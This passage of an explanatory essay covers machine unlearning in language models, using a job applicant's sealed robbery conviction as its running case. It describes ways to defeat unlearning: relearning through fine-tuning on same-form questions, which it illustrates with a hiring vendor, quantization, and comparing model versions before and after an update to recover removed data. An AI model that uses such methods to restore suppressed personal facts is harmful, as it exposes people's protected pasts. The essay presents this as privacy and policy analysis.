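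TOFU gives two scores. Forget quality compares the unlearned model with that ideal one. For each question, software calculates the probability each model assigns to the correct answer relative to wrong ones, and a statistical test checks whether the two models' results differ. A score near 1 means the test found no difference. Model utility measures how well the unlearned model still answers questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and the wider world.

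None of the methods that Maini and colleagues tried worked well. Gradient ascent showed the trade-off most clearly, since pushing harder to forget a few authors also erased much of the model's other knowledge. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) found that models treated with the older methods mostly answered in nonsense when they had to forget 5% or 10% of authors. Those answers reveal nothing, but they are still a failure because a user can infer from them that somebody has removed something. A model that had never heard of an author would make a sensible guess.

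The scores then improved quickly. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* reached a forget quality of 0.99 when forgetting 1% of the authors, but that setting has only two authors and 40 questions, too few for the test to detect small differences. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) reports nearly ideal forgetting of 10% of the authors with no overall loss of utility.

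These results are less useful to the applicant than they look. *FAME* (2025) points out that TOFU tests only the removal of everything about a person, whereas people who make privacy requests often want a single fact removed. The applicant wants the model to forget the robbery but remember the ten years of work. Invented authors may also be easier to forget than real people, because the model learned about them only briefly, at the end of its training.

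### Facts about real people

A later benchmark, RWKU, uses facts about famous people that models have already learned. It includes direct questions about the unwanted facts, questions designed to trick the model into revealing them, and questions about neighbouring facts that the model should keep. Pang and colleagues' method beat the next best by 34% on forgetting and kept other knowledge about as well as its competitors. But RWKU has no retrained model for comparison, so Yoon and colleagues regard it as a test of how well a method suppresses knowledge.

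Facts that seem to have been removed from a model can return when someone trains it further. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) tested this in *RepSelect* by removing five kinds of material from models, including facts about real people. They stopped each method once it had changed the model's general behaviour by a small fixed amount. They then trained the model on similar material and asked questions that this training had not covered. The remaining drop in the probability of correct answers was 4 to 40 times larger with their own method than with the best of five older methods, and their method kept general test scores within 1% to 2% of the original. The ratio is large partly because the older methods' effect had nearly vanished.

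Sondej and colleagues also found a likely reason why further training can undo older methods. Those methods mostly change broad patterns that a topic shares with ordinary text, and further training restores these patterns first. Their own method avoids the shared patterns and changes details specific to the unwanted facts.

Further training can bring back forgotten facts even if it doesn't contain them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that training on questions about other people restored forgotten answers when the questions had the same sentence form as the original ones. Training on text about the same people in a different form did not. An earlier benchmark study found that a shared topic mattered most, so the cause is still in dispute. Under either explanation, a hiring vendor could restore a model's forgotten knowledge of convictions by training it on thousands of questions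 like "What was this person convicted of?", because they would supply both the form and the topic.

A fair test of whether removed facts have returned includes a second model that never had those facts and gets the same further training. Otherwise, a researcher could mistake a lucky guess for a recovered memory. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) makes this comparison for a simpler kind of model that stores facts as a graph.

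Compression can also undo unlearning. Companies often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, a process called quantization. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and the software rounds to the nearest tenth, both versions become 0.5 and the change is lost. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) explains that small changes spread across the whole model are the most likely to disappear, so its method makes larger changes in selected layers. *KUDA* (2026) and *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also report methods whose effects largely survive rounding to 4 bits per weight. Their tests used material such as news, books and hazardous science, so a developer would still have to check that the methods work on information about one person's conviction.

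### Removing data and suppressing answers

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that people confuse two aims of "unlearning": removing the influence of certain training data and stopping a model from producing certain answers. Achieving one doesn't achieve the other.

A model that refuses to mention the robbery may still have information about it in its weights. A refusal won't satisfy a law that requires the developer to remove the data. A model can also produce content its developer didn't deliberately train it on. Bogen and colleagues describe an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures that could still draw Mickey Mouse, because the pictures included people's holiday photographs from Disney World. They also describe a person whose health records a developer has removed. The model may still infer the person's illness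 if it learned from data about similar people and a user types in the person's address and other details.

They conclude that lawmakers should first decide which aim they have, and that in many cases people mainly care about the model's answers. Courts could then ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts, since no method will be perfect. They also expected little technical improvement soon. That forecast now looks too pessimistic, because the 2026 results show that some methods withstand further training and compression much better. But their main argument doesn't depend on the forecast, because even if the article were removed perfectly, a model could still infer the robbery or read about it elsewhere.

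*SoK* (2025), a survey, defends suppressing information as the practical choice where nobody can guarantee its removal. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that aim to match retraining, and call the rest suppression, editing or refusal. They agree that keeping a model from answering is often enough when the only worry is disclosure.

A hiring model could refuse to discuss the applicant's robbery and still give the applicant a lower score because of it. Yoon and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which a model trained without permission on another company's solutions to maths problems refuses to repeat them but is still better at maths because of them. In hiring, the refusal would make matters worse, because the applicant would have no way to find out why they scored lower. To detect this, an auditor could submit the same application many times under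 the applicant's name and under invented names that suggest the same sex and ethnic background. If the applicant's own name consistently scores lower, the model is probably using something it learned about them.

### Facts that lapse by date

Unlearning research mostly deals with a single request or a small batch, but old convictions lapse every day. If 3.65 million people had records that lapsed evenly over ten years, 1,000 people's records would lapse each day, and a developer who updated the model monthly would have to remove about 30,000 people's records at a time. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) mainly tests removing one person at a time, producing a separate edited model for each of 100 real people. It also tests several removals in succession, but far fewer than 30,000 a month.

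With SISA, a developer could put all the articles about convictions that lapse in the same year into one shard, and retrain only that shard when the year came. This would work if the dates were fixed, but a new offence can restart the waiting period, and a legislature can change its length. Articles about other subjects also often mention a crime, and these may be in other shards.

Someone would also have to tell the developer which people's records had lapsed. For sealed convictions, that means regularly sending a private company a list of the people the seal protects. Regular updates to the model could also reveal the names to outsiders. Grasshoff and colleagues describe attacks that compare a model's answers before and after unlearning to recover the removed data. Someone who kept the November version of a model could compare it with the December version to look for removed convictions.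 Other companies may also have built models from the November version, and the developer and the applicant may not know that those models exist.

Even a model that has lost all information about the robbery can find it again through a search. Xu and colleagues use the term "split forgetting" for cases in which one part of a system has lost a fact but another part, such as a database, a cache or the agent's memory, still supplies it. In one experiment they describe, researchers removed 100 medical questions and answers from both a model's weights and its memory. Searches of the memory then found none of them, but the model still answered 73% of the questions correctly. Some of those answers may have come from general medical knowledge, so it is hard to tell whether the model kept a fact or inferred it.

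Models are good at such inferences. Staufer cites an experiment in which large models predicted traits such as location, sex or income from people's Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy. An agent could similarly suspect a conviction from gaps in a CV, and unlearning the newspaper article would not prevent that.

Unlearning also provides no way to make a fact count for less. It aims to produce a model that never saw the fact, so it treats a robbery from last year and one from ten years ago alike. Stopping the process halfway wouldn't make the robbery count half as much. The model might mention the robbery in half its answers, so the applicant would face the full conviction on some days and none of it on others. It might also lose the date and keep the crime, which would be worse for the applicant than no unlearning at all. Discounting a fact by age requires its date, which a model can't reliably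 recall from its weights.

### When unlearning is the right tool

Unlearning makes sense when the model has memorized the information. Suppose New York seals the applicant's conviction, but a model with no search tool and no stored notes still answers "convicted of robbery" when someone types the applicant's name. Deleting the employer's files or sending a court order to a background-check company wouldn't change that answer. Unlearning would need to remove one known fact about one person, which is close to what researchers have tested. The case for it is stronger if the statement is false, for example because the model has confused the applicant with the robber, since nobody has a legitimate use for a false statement.

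The developer should first confirm that the fact comes from the weights by running a test like Staufer's with every outside source switched off. A filter can block the answer in the meantime. After unlearning, the developer should ask the model about the robbery in different words and languages, check that it still knows the applicant's other public history, and repeat the tests on the compressed version that customers will use. The developer should also keep the article out of the next model's training data, or the work will have to start again. If the model's weights are already public, these steps help only where people use the new version.

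An employer can protect everyone else much more easily by having its software remove the applicant's name and address before the application reaches the model and restore them afterwards. The model then has little with which to connect the application to a newspaper story, even if its weights contain that story. An unusual career or a small home town could still identify the applicant, so the employer should test this precaution as well. But it takes effect the same day for every applicant, and nobody has to list the people whose past the model should forget.
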